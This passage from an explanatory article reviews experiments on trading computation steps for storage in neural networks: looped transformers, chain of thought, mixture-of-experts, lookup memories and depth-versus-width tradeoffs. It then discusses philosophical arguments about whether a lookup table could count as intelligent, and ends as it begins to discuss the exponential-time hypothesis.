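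These puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. The later move still affected the output, and a classifier could identify it with up to 79% accuracy. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while the right answer usually involved a sacrifice. When they reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

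A learned preference for safe play can therefore override a line the network has computed correctly. Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements this preference, so it may or may not resemble a stored table. The training method did not cause the problem, since a search like the one used in training put an average of 93% of its visits on the right move in these puzzles. The preference probably suits the ordinary games in the training data, where winning sacrifices are rare.

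## Experiments that add time or storage separately

To learn how a model would do with more steps or more storage, researchers train similar models that differ mainly in one of the two. Changing the numbers inside a trained model can't show this, though it can show which parts matter to an answer. If time and storage are separate resources, extra steps should help most with questions that take several stages, and extra storage with recalling facts.

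Few changes to a model affect only one resource:

| Change | Parameters | Total work per answer | Steps in order | Working space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write out intermediate steps | same | more | more | more |
| Repeat the same layers | same | more | more | same or more |
| Add parameters of which each token uses only a few | more | about the same | same | same |
| Add scratch tokens | almost the same | more | same | more |
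| Make the network deeper and narrower | same | about the same | more | less per layer |

### Writing out intermediate steps

With chain of thought, a language model writes intermediate steps as text before it answers, which gives it more sequential computation from the same parameters. A fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately can't solve problems outside TC⁰. Theorists showed in 2021 that with enough written steps, such a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, and therefore any algorithm. But a Turing machine moves along its tape one cell at a time, so it runs ordinary programs slowly.

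In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) instead simulate a word RAM, a standard model of a computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step. The transformer records each change to memory as an address followed by a value, and reads a cell by using attention to find the latest entry with that address. A program that takes t steps on an input of length n needs about t × log²(n + t) tokens, or t × log(n + t) if it doesn't multiply or divide. Earlier constructions could need about t². Sorting a million numbers takes about 20 million steps on a word RAM. Ignoring constant factors, simulating the sort takes roughly 500 million tokens with this method and up to 20 trillion by way of a Turing machine.

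The three proofs don't quite cover ordinary language models. One lets the network's width grow slowly with the length of the computation, so longer computations need new parameters. Another keeps the width fixed but passes vectors from step to step instead of written tokens. The third also keeps the width fixed but adds a recurrent layer.

In this construction, the transcript holds the program's whole memory, so chain of thought adds working space as well as time. Comparing a model with and without it therefore can't show whether the added time or the added space helped. But the written steps don't enlarge the stored table.

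### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it answers, feeding each pass's output into the next. This multiplies the number of sequential steps without adding parameters or text. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) found that on synthetic tasks such as addition, a few layers looped several times nearly match a network of the same total depth whose layers are all separate. For example, four layers looped three times would do nearly as well as twelve separate layers, and much better than four layers used once.

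Such tasks need few stored facts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, also tested storage, using invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained networks of one million to 40 million parameters, some with a single pass through the layers and some with four. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the extra passes did not increase storage capacity.

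They then trained networks to do nested arithmetic modulo 23 and give the answer at once. Each operation has only 23 × 23 = 529 possible cases, so there is little to store, and the difficulty comes from the number of operations. The table gives accuracy on the longest expressions each network trained on.

| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, used once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
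| 2 layers, looped 6 times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, used once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, looped 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, used once | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, looped twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, used once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Looping helped at every size. More surprisingly, the 12-layer network did far worse on 24 operations than three layers looped four times, even though it does as much computation and has more parameters. It could in principle have matched the looped network by giving each group of three layers the same weights, but training didn't find that solution. Looping therefore not only adds steps but also forces the network to reuse one procedure, which suits a task where the same rules apply repeatedly. Looped networks also needed fewer training examples to answer questions that combine three stored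 facts.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two full-sized looped language models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. These matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most tests, although other developers had trained the ordinary models on different data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the smaller base model scored 41% after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after four.

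Extra loops raise the score even on a test that depends so much on knowledge. One reason is that the model was trained to use up to four loops, so stopping after one cuts its computation short. Running more than four didn't help, and the score slipped to 64% after eight. On olympiad problems, a version of the larger model trained to reason in text fell from 76% with four loops to 39% with eight.

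Another possible reason is that recalling a fact can itself take several steps. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained small looped networks on biographies and measured how well a decoder could read the facts after each loop. In networks with eight loops, the decoder came within 5% of its final score after about 3.8 loops when the network had stored 20,000 biographies and after about 6.7 loops when it had stored 100,000, though the final scores were almost the same.

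A larger store does not necessarily need more steps. Networks with only four loops stored the same 100,000 biographies and had nearly finished retrieval after 3.8 loops, so networks seem to spread retrieval over whatever loops they have. When Massoli and colleagues trained networks to answer after every loop, with a separate output stage for each, nearly all the information was available after the first loop.

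When a question chains several facts together, a network needs each answer to look up the next. In looped networks trained on such questions, the intermediate answers became readable in the order of the chain. When Massoli and colleagues replaced the part of the network's state that represented one intermediate answer, the later intermediate answers and the final answer changed to match.

### More steps than in training

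A looped network can also run for longer on harder questions. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained one to decide whether a path led from one point in a graph to another. The network lets information cross only one link per step, so a path of eight links takes at least eight steps. After training on paths of up to five links, it solved paths of up to eight perfectly when it had enough steps. With one step too few, its accuracy was no better than chance. An ordinary transformer with about four times the parameters scored 77% on paths of six links and was at chance from eight onwards.

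At ten links, though, the looped network failed no matter how long it ran. Doubling its width raised its accuracy there to 84%, but the extra width added both parameters and computation per step, so time alone doesn't explain the gain.

The looped network's advantage over ordinary transformers also disappeared on two other tasks, evaluating nested true-or-false expressions and working out family relations from shuffled sentences. Neither task builds in a rule of one link per step. Ordinary transformers with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters did up to two percentage points better on problems harder than those in training. The looped network's main benefit on these tasks was its smaller size.

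Training a network to answer after every step sped up recall for Massoli and colleagues, but it hurt performance in Chen's experiments. On paths of twelve links, networks trained this way were right 65–69% of the time after a single step, when information could have crossed at most one link. Chen concludes that they had learned to guess from clues such as how densely connected the graph was. The networks no longer solved paths of ten links, even with more steps and the greater width.

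### Adding experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward blocks, called experts. Adding experts gives the model more parameters while the computation per token stays about the same. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) concludes that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning.

Results from the Chinese company DeepSeek make the picture less tidy. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens. All four use 3.8 billion parameters for each token, but they differ in how many they store. Two of them also have a lookup memory called Engram. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

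| Test | No experts, 4.1B | Experts, 26.7B | Experts and lookup, 26.7B | Experts and larger lookup, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (mostly reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
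| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Adding experts raised the TriviaQA score by 15.8 points and the GSM8K score by 22.9. Points on different tests aren't directly comparable, but maths clearly improved along with factual recall. This may be partly because maths problems also require knowledge, such as the meanings of words and the usual methods of solution. Each expert also performs a calculation as well as storing information, so a larger set gives the router more calculations to choose from.

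### A lookup memory inside a language model

Engram is closer to a pure table. It is meant to replace work that ordinary models do to recognise familiar phrases. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of how one model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the first two layers represent only the country. The next layers represent a royal title, and by the sixth layer the model represents Diana herself. A lookup could supply the same information in one step.

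At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three. It first merges variants of the same word, such as those with and without a capital letter, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. That still leaves about 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, far too many to give each its own table row, so a hash function (a quick fixed formula) turns each sequence into a row number in a much smaller table.

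Many sequences have to share a row. To help distinguish them, Engram uses eight hash functions for each of the two sequence lengths, each with its own table, and joins the resulting 16 rows into one vector. Two sequences of the same length may share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share one in all eight. The values in the rows are learned during training, like the model's other parameters.

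The lookup returns the same vector for a phrase wherever it occurs, even if the context changes its meaning. Engram therefore compares the vector with the model's current state, which already reflects earlier words, and computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the vector by the gate before passing it on, so a vector that doesn't fit the context has almost no effect when the gate is near 0.

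Engram reads a fixed number of rows per token, so its table can grow without adding work. The choice of rows depends only on the text, so the computer can also fetch them ahead of time. When Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics processor, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ran at most 2.8% slower.

One experiment varied how the parameters left idle for any given token were split between experts and a lookup table, while keeping the total number of parameters and the number used per token fixed. Models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters both did best with 20–25% of the idle parameters in the table. In the larger model, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. Putting about 60% in the table gave roughly the same loss as having no table, and models with still less for experts did worse.

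Every model in the comparison did the same amount of computation per token, so this middle optimum does not show the best balance between computing and storing, though it is sometimes read that way. The models differed in how they accessed their stored parameters, either through experts that calculate or directly by lookup. The experiment shows that a model benefits from having both.

In the 26.7-billion-parameter models in the table above, Cheng and colleagues replaced 17 of 72 experts with a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters. Scores rose by 5.0 points on BBH, a reasoning test, but by only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which test factual knowledge. This suggests that the added storage did not mainly help with facts.

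Cheng and colleagues argue that lookup frees the early layers from assembling familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. When they read off a prediction after each layer, the models with Engram got close to their final answer in earlier layers. The internal state at layer 5 of the model with Engram most resembled the state at about layer 12 of the model without it. In a smaller 12-layer model, a single lookup module worked best at layer 2 and helped less the later it was placed, as expected if lookup replaces work done in the early layers.

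These results support the idea that Engram saves steps, but they don't show that the model uses them for reasoning. A more direct test would use a model with Engram and fewer layers. If it still matched the full-depth model on reasoning, the lookup would have made up for the missing layers.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the lookup off in the finished model. The model then kept only 29–44% of its score on tests of facts but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. It evidently stored many facts in the table. It may not have needed a table to hold them, since the model with experts alone scored almost as well on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that switching off a part that was always present in training can disrupt the rest of the model.

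### Loops and memory in the same model

Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) added both time and storage to a 12-layer language model with about 200 million parameters in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*. Each layer could repeat up to three times and learned when to stop. For comparison, they trained a model with 36 separate layers, which does about as much computation as looping the 12 layers three times but has many more parameters. They measured maths performance by how poorly the model predicted the text of the correct solution, in bits per byte, so lower is better.

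| Model | Commonsense accuracy | Maths, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 loops each | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| 36 separate layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |
| 12 looped layers with memory, best version | 51.1% | 1.616 |
| 36 wider layers | 53.5% | 1.761 |

Looping gave better results in maths, while separate layers gave better results on commonsense questions, which rely more on stored knowledge. We would expect this pattern if time and storage were separate resources. The comparison is fairly clean because both approaches used the same amount of computation.

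The evidence on memory is weaker. Frey and colleagues gave each layer 1,024 memory slots, and all layers shared another 512. They tested three versions, which differed only in how far the gate to the memory was open when training began. All three improved on maths, but only one improved in commonsense accuracy. The other two scored 47.2% and 48.1% on commonsense, below the looped model without memory. Frey and colleagues still conclude that memory helps with commonsense, though they describe their results as preliminary. Each time the model reads from a bank of slots, it compares its state with every slot in that bank, so this memory adds computation, unlike Engram's table.

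### Exchanging scratch tokens for steps

If time and space can replace each other, a network with more space should need fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) tests this on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The network has 3.2 million parameters and a single layer, which it can repeat up to 18 times. Besides the puzzle's 81 cells, it has memory tokens that correspond to no cell. Their starting values are parameters, but the network rewrites the tokens at every step, so they are working space, a different kind of space from Engram's.

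Training included a small penalty for each step, so the network had a reason to stop early.

| Memory tokens | Average steps | Puzzles solved | Tokens × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 57.1% | 1,032 |
| 16 | 11.50 | 58.0% | 1,116 |
| 32 | 10.29 | 56.9% | 1,163 |
| 64 | 8.25 | 54.9% | 1,196 |

With more memory tokens, the network took fewer sequential steps but did more work in parallel, because each step covered more tokens. From 8 to 32 memory tokens, the average number of steps fell by 11% with almost no change in accuracy. From 8 to 64, the steps fell by 29%, but the number of token updates rose by 16%. The number of comparisons nearly doubled over that range, because attention compares every token with every other.

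Each row of the table comes from a single training run, and the drop from 11.60 to 11.50 steps could easily be chance. In three runs per setting without the penalty, most networks used nearly all 18 steps, and only some showed the saving.

The network can trade steps for memory tokens only within a middle range of token counts. With no memory tokens, it solved only about 2.5% of puzzles in all three runs, even with 18 steps available, so extra steps can't make up for having no scratch space in this network. One run in three failed with 4 tokens, and the same was true with 64. Too many memory tokens seem to draw attention away from the puzzle. Sapunov notes that other looped networks solve these puzzles without such tokens because they carry information between steps in other ways.

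More steps also helped after training. One network trained with at most 18 steps solved 52% of puzzles near that limit and 66% after 36 steps, with no new parameters. But more steps helped little when training data was scarce. With only 1,000 training puzzles and altered copies of them, the network learned its training set almost perfectly but solved 6–8% of new puzzles.

### Deeper or wider

In looped models, extra steps also mean extra work. Making a network deeper and narrower adds sequential steps while keeping the number of parameters and the work per token about the same. Fahim and Karim (2026) compared language models this way in *The Depth Delusion* and argue that most large models are too deep.

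| Approximate size | Layers | Width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 | 2,560 | 2.847 |
| 1 billion | 24 | 1,792 | 2.821 |
| 1 billion | 48 | 1,280 | 2.839 |
| 1 billion | 80 | 1,024 | 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 3,840 | 2.553 |
| 3 billion | 40 | 2,432 | 2.519 |
| 3 billion | 72 | 1,792 | 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2.298 |
| 7 billion | 64 | 2,816 | 2.417 |

Very deep, narrow models did clearly worse. At 7 billion parameters, the deeper model gave the right next token about 11% less probability on average. But shape hardly mattered over a broad middle range. At 1 billion parameters, models with 12, 24 and 48 layers were within 0.03 of one another.

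Fahim and Karim attribute the losses at great depth to training. The signal that adjusts the weights weakens as it travels back through the layers, so the earliest layers learn slowly, especially in narrow networks. If they are right, the extra steps are available but training fails to make good use of them. Fahim and Karim used a standard design without newer methods for stabilising deep networks, and they say those methods might move the limit.

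The comparison at 7 billion parameters is also uneven. In the full list of results, the 64-layer model has 6.38 billion parameters and the 32-layer one has 6.86 billion, and the deeper model received about 10% less training computation. Elsewhere, the paper gives the deeper model's size as 7.08 billion parameters. Each model had only one training run, and the loss was measured on the training text, though the models saw each passage only once.

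Their rule for the greatest useful depth is 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width. By this rule, they conclude that GPT-3, with 96 layers, is more than four times as deep as is useful. But the rule gives 19 layers for a width of 2,432, and their best model of that width has 40. They also advise increasing width 2.8 times as fast as depth, but they base this on constants from a 2020 study of other models, not on the values they fitted themselves.

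The loss also averages over every token in ordinary web text, and many of those tokens can be predicted without a long chain of steps. A network shape that suits web text may therefore not suit problems that require many steps. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks did much better with eight layers than with two at the same number of parameters.

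## Why the size of a table matters to arguments about intelligence

Researchers examine a network's internals or retrain it to find out whether it computes its answers or looks them up. Philosophers have asked whether the difference matters when the answers are the same. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) traces the question to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy remarked that a machine with a complete dictionary of responses would pass for a thinking machine without doing what we usually call thinking.

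### A machine that stores every conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machines by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. This test led to a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The philosopher Ned Block attacks that definition in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

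Block's counterexample is a lookup table. Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. When the judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. In a smaller version, the programmers choose a single reply to each remark, so the list becomes a tree.

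According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own skill. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, intelligent beings needn't all think alike, but some processes, such as looking up a whole conversation, don't count as intelligent.

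As a rough count, Block assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Only the judge's 50 sentences create new branches in the tree, so the tree needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) lets the judge type up to 85 words at a time, mostly from a vocabulary of 10,000, and estimates 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks per turn. Over fifty turns, the tree would have more than 10^18,000 nodes, somewhat above the 10^17,500 that McDermott gives. Either tree is an extreme case of trading storage for time, since the machine only has to move down one branch for each remark.

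### How long a table could keep talking

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and asks how long a test it could pass if it had to exist in this universe. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, and so doubles the size of the table. The longest conversation a table can cover therefore grows only as the logarithm of the available storage.

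Shieber sets a generous upper limit on the universe's storage by assuming that every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres stores one bit. That comes to 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰, or about 2⁶⁷⁰. A table of that size could cover conversations of up to about 670 bits. English text is predictable enough to carry only about one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Storing 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much would raise the limit to only about 800 words. In Block's tree, only the judge's words count towards these limits, so a test in which the machine talks half the time would have to last about twice as long to reach them.

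Most of that storage would be useless in a conversation because its signals would take too long to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, counts only the storage that light can reach during the test, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could last 5.6 seconds in the test.

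A machine with a small table could pass a single long test if it happened to have stored the replies that judge needed. Shieber therefore treats the judge's questions as a random sample. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of k randomly chosen conversations is below e^(−k/16), or about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that does this well can almost certainly handle more than half of all possible conversations, and a table for half of them is nearly as impossible as a table for all of them. The argument assumes that the machine's makers didn't know the questions in advance. It doesn't prove that the machine is intelligent, and Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection to the test.

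### Adding twenty numbers

In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Searle argues that the man would not understand Chinese even if he memorized the book. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque replies that this depends on what is in the book. He studies addition instead of conversation because nobody can say exactly what a program needs in order to converse.

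In Levesque's version, a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sums. Book A has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections for the second number, and so on for all twenty. The person can follow the numbers to the right entry and copy out the sum without adding, but the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Storing each set of numbers in only one order would reduce that by a factor of about 10¹⁸, but the book would still be impossible to make.

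Book B is a pamphlet with a table of the 100 sums of two digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorizes the pamphlet has learned to add, even without knowing that the procedure is called addition. Books C and D have tables of intermediate size. Book D treats pairs of digits as single digits in base 100, and Book C treats each ten-digit number as one digit in base 10¹⁰.

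| Book | Stored sums | Lookups for one list | Is the reader adding, according to Levesque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 | no |
| C | 10²⁰ | 20, plus some for carries | yes |
| D | 10,000 | about 300 | yes |
| B | 100 | 600 | yes |

Book C shows that a large table doesn't by itself disqualify a method from counting as addition. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a person could use the same 10²⁰ entries to look up each answer directly, and Levesque wouldn't call that adding. With Book C, the person also has a procedure for combining entries, and that procedure extends easily to longer lists and longer numbers.

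Correct answers to unseen questions help show whether someone is looking answers up, because there are so many possible questions. If a book held 10²⁰ of Book A's entries, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. Someone who gets even a few random lists right must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole answers.

It is less certain that someone who can't look up the sums must be adding. Levesque argues that without lookup, the only option is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that any such method counts as addition if it works on every list. But his count of table entries doesn't rule out a method that works on most lists and fails on others, like the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for three-digit arithmetic in language models. For conversation, he argues by comparison that if nobody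 can fake the addition of twenty numbers, it is hard to believe that anyone could fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese, which is far more complex.

### Polynomial and exponential size

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) recounts how the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson answers people who say that no computer could ever imitate a mind. Suppose two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of all such exchanges would have about 2^(10²⁰) rows and wouldn't fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle produce every reply by looking it up. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that consciousness involves processes that no computer can simulate. Aaronson answers that such an argument should be about how much time, memory or program length the imitation would take.

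The important difference is between polynomial and exponential growth. Doubling the length of the conversation roughly squares the number of rows in the table, while a program whose size grows as the square of the length only quadruples. Those who side with Penrose could conjecture that nothing much smaller than the table would work. Nobody has proved this, and language models are strong evidence against it, since they hold long conversations with parameters that fit in a single data centre.

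Some of Searle's critics agree that a giant table would understand nothing, but argue that a compact program could give the same replies only if it represented concepts, learned and reasoned. Two machines that give identical replies could then differ in understanding because one is exponentially larger. Aaronson finds this idea interesting but doesn't commit to it.

Šekrst and Skansi say that a huge table computes an answer without solving the problem, and that efficient computation seems necessary for consciousness, at least for selected problems. They don't think efficiency is sufficient, because an ordinary computer multiplies ten-digit numbers quickly without being conscious. They also treat speed as more important than memory when we judge whether something is intelligent. That ranking works poorly for Block's tree, which replies very quickly and is implausible only because of its size.

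### Logical possibility and physical limits

Block anticipated the objection that his machine could never exist. He replied that if the definition of intelligence as sensible conversation is a claim about what the word means, a single logically possible counterexample refutes it. If the definition is instead a law of human psychology, limits on storage are still irrelevant, because they come from physics and psychology could be the same in a world where matter held more information.

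Block also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of this universe, in which case the whole table could fit in a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that, according to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits the information inside it, however finely its matter divides. This rules out the tiny table in our universe but doesn't make it logically impossible. Šekrst and Skansi cite the computer scientist Ian Parberry for a stronger claim, that computation uses resources in every possible world. Block's machine is compatible with that claim, since it needs a great deal of storage and does very little work per reply.

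Block and Shieber can therefore both be right. Block's machine shows that conversing sensibly is not the same as being intelligent, but if a real machine converses sensibly, Shieber's calculation makes that good evidence that it isn't a table of whole conversations. McDermott reports a similar argument by Copeland and Proudfoot, who say that Turing never meant to define thinking and needed his test to work only in the actual world.

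Other replies deny that the table would behave as well as Block supposes. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. One apparent weakness is that a table completed last year can't discuss this week's news. Block replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't either, and that programmers could update the table. Another objection is that any fixed table eventually runs out of responses. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

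### Evidence of intelligence, or part of it?

A defender of the behavioural definition could add a condition about size, so that a machine is intelligent if it replies sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He also thinks the condition can't be stated well. If a machine only has to postpone exponential growth until the test is over, some version of his table may qualify. If it has to avoid such growth altogether, people may not qualify, since human thinking may also rely on methods that work only because everyday problems are short.

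Block offers another counterexample that the size condition doesn't exclude. A computer could imitate a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body. It would solve the same equations over and over, so its size wouldn't have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thinks such a machine arguably isn't intelligent, because it only calculates particle paths. This intuition is much less widely shared than the one about the table. Block later told Shieber that a similar claim, about a machine that simulates a person's psychology, went too far.

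Shieber defends the size condition as a precise way of saying that the machine hasn't memorized its replies, and adds that a judge can check the condition from outside by making the test long enough. But small size rules out only memorization. A two-way radio is small and gives sensible replies because someone at the other end is thinking of them, so small size is evidence about a machine only if the machine gets no outside help.

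### Smaller tables with tricks

Shieber's limit applies to tables that store whole conversations. Block suggests combining a few trees with tricks like those in ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. He thinks tricks might shrink the table enough, without making the machine any smarter, if it only had to do as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person.

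McDermott doubts that tricks could shrink the tree enough. One trick would be to store the judge's name in a separate memory cell, so that the tree doesn't need a separate branch for every name. With a million possible names, this would cut the number of nodes by at most a factor of a million, which takes 6 off an exponent of more than 18,000. Getting down to 10¹⁵ nodes would take about 3,000 independent savings of that size. McDermott argues that anyone who tried would have to work out how to represent knowledge, grammar and changes of topic, which is ordinary research in artificial intelligence. The resulting program would no longer be trivial, but it still might not think, because a large collection of crude rules might converse well enough to pass and have little in common with reasoning.

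McDermott also questions whether the full table is as stupid as it looks. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, and an automatic optimizer turned it into a table by working out its replies to every possible hour of conversation. No programmer would have written the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should also grant them to the optimized version, whose main difference is that it can run for only an hour.

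This answers Block's complaint that the table merely repeats its programmers' intelligence. But Block says the machine would still lack intelligence if the stored conversations had come into existence by themselves, because its information processing lacks the necessary "richness". He admits he can't say exactly what this richness is. The optimizer moves nearly all the processing ahead of the conversation, leaving only a lookup to do during it. McDermott's argument therefore works only if a machine can be intelligent because of processing completed before anyone asks it a question.

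## Whether the tradeoff erases the line between algorithm and table

The optimizer in McDermott's argument has a real counterpart in the partial evaluator, a program that takes another program and some of its inputs, does all the work that depends only on those inputs, and writes a new program to do the rest. It can turn a procedure into a table without changing any answer, which supports the view that no real line separates the two. On the opposite view, the tradeoff makes the line clearer, because a table must grow exponentially as inputs get longer while a program stays the same size.

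### Turning a procedure into a table

Column addition uses a table of 200 digit sums, with and without an incoming carry. If the first number is always 47, a partial evaluator can drop every entry except those that add a digit to 7 in the ones column or to 4 in the tens column. Thirty entries remain, ten for the ones column and twenty for the tens column, where a carry may arrive. If the second number is also always 86, the new program just prints 133. Specializing the program to each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 produces the full table of answers.

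Partial evaluation also blurs the difference between data and instructions. A general lookup routine specialized to one table becomes a long series of "if" statements with no separate table. In 1971 the Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura pointed out that specializing an interpreter (a program that runs other programs one instruction at a time) to a particular program gives a compiled version of that program, in which what the interpreter read as data has become instructions. Defining a table as data and an algorithm as instructions therefore doesn't separate the two.

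There is no gap between the two ends either. Column addition also works with blocks of several digits, which take a larger table and fewer lookups. For six-digit numbers:

| Digits in each block | Table entries | Lookups per sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 6 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 million | 2 |
| 6 | 2 trillion | 1 |

The instructions are the same in every row. With six-digit blocks there is only one block, so there is no incoming carry. Half the entries therefore go unused, and the other half are the full table. In that sense a table is a procedure with one step, and there is no identifiable row where adding stops and looking up begins.

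This shows that any line drawn between algorithm and table within the series would be arbitrary, but the two ends still differ. The last row needs ten billion times as many entries as the first. Partial evaluation also preserves answers only for the inputs it covers, so the six-digit table has no entry for 1,000,000 plus 1, which the original program can compute.

The conversion is also mechanical only from program to table. Going from a table back to a short program requires finding the regularity in the table, and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every table. Training a network goes in this harder direction and sometimes succeeds. For example, Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on 30% of a table of sums and learned to compute sums by adding angles.

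### Growth rates and finite machines

Each extra digit multiplies the size of the full addition table by 100, while the table for column addition has 200 entries at every length. The methods in between look up blocks of digits, and they can also be sorted by how fast their tables grow with d, the number of digits in each number. Blocks of three digits need 2 million entries however long the numbers are. Blocks of d/2 digits need 2 × 10^d entries, which is still exponential, while blocks of log₁₀ d digits need 2d², which is polynomial. A principled line between algorithm and table can therefore be drawn between polynomial and exponential growth, and it doesn't depend on what counts as data.

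The main objection is that a trained network is a single finite circuit and so has no growth rate. In the block method, for example, "use blocks of three digits" and "use blocks half as long as the numbers" both give 2 million entries and two lookups for six-digit numbers. As the numbers get longer, the table stays the same size under the first rule but grows exponentially under the second. The growth rate is a property of the rule, and an engineer who examined the six-digit machine could not tell which rule its maker had followed.

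One reply is to study the training recipe instead of a single network. Developers can train a series of networks for longer and longer inputs and measure how large each has to be. This shows how network size grows with input length under that recipe, but the networks may work in unrelated ways, like the members of a non-uniform family of circuits.

Another reply is to test the same network on longer inputs than it saw in training. If it answers correctly, it handled them without storing more. A failure is harder to interpret, because a network doing addition can have a correct table of digit sums and still match up digits from different columns.

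The objection also applies to machines that everyone agrees do arithmetic. An eight-digit pocket calculator is finite and has no growth rate, yet its circuits add by carrying, as anyone can check from the wiring diagram. So a finite machine can follow a procedure, but a growth rate can't be what makes this true, and we need some description that applies at a single size.

### The exponential-time hypothesis

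Some growth rates hold only at sizes that no machine could reach. The clearest recent case is the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Exhaustive search on a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below some fixed fraction of n.

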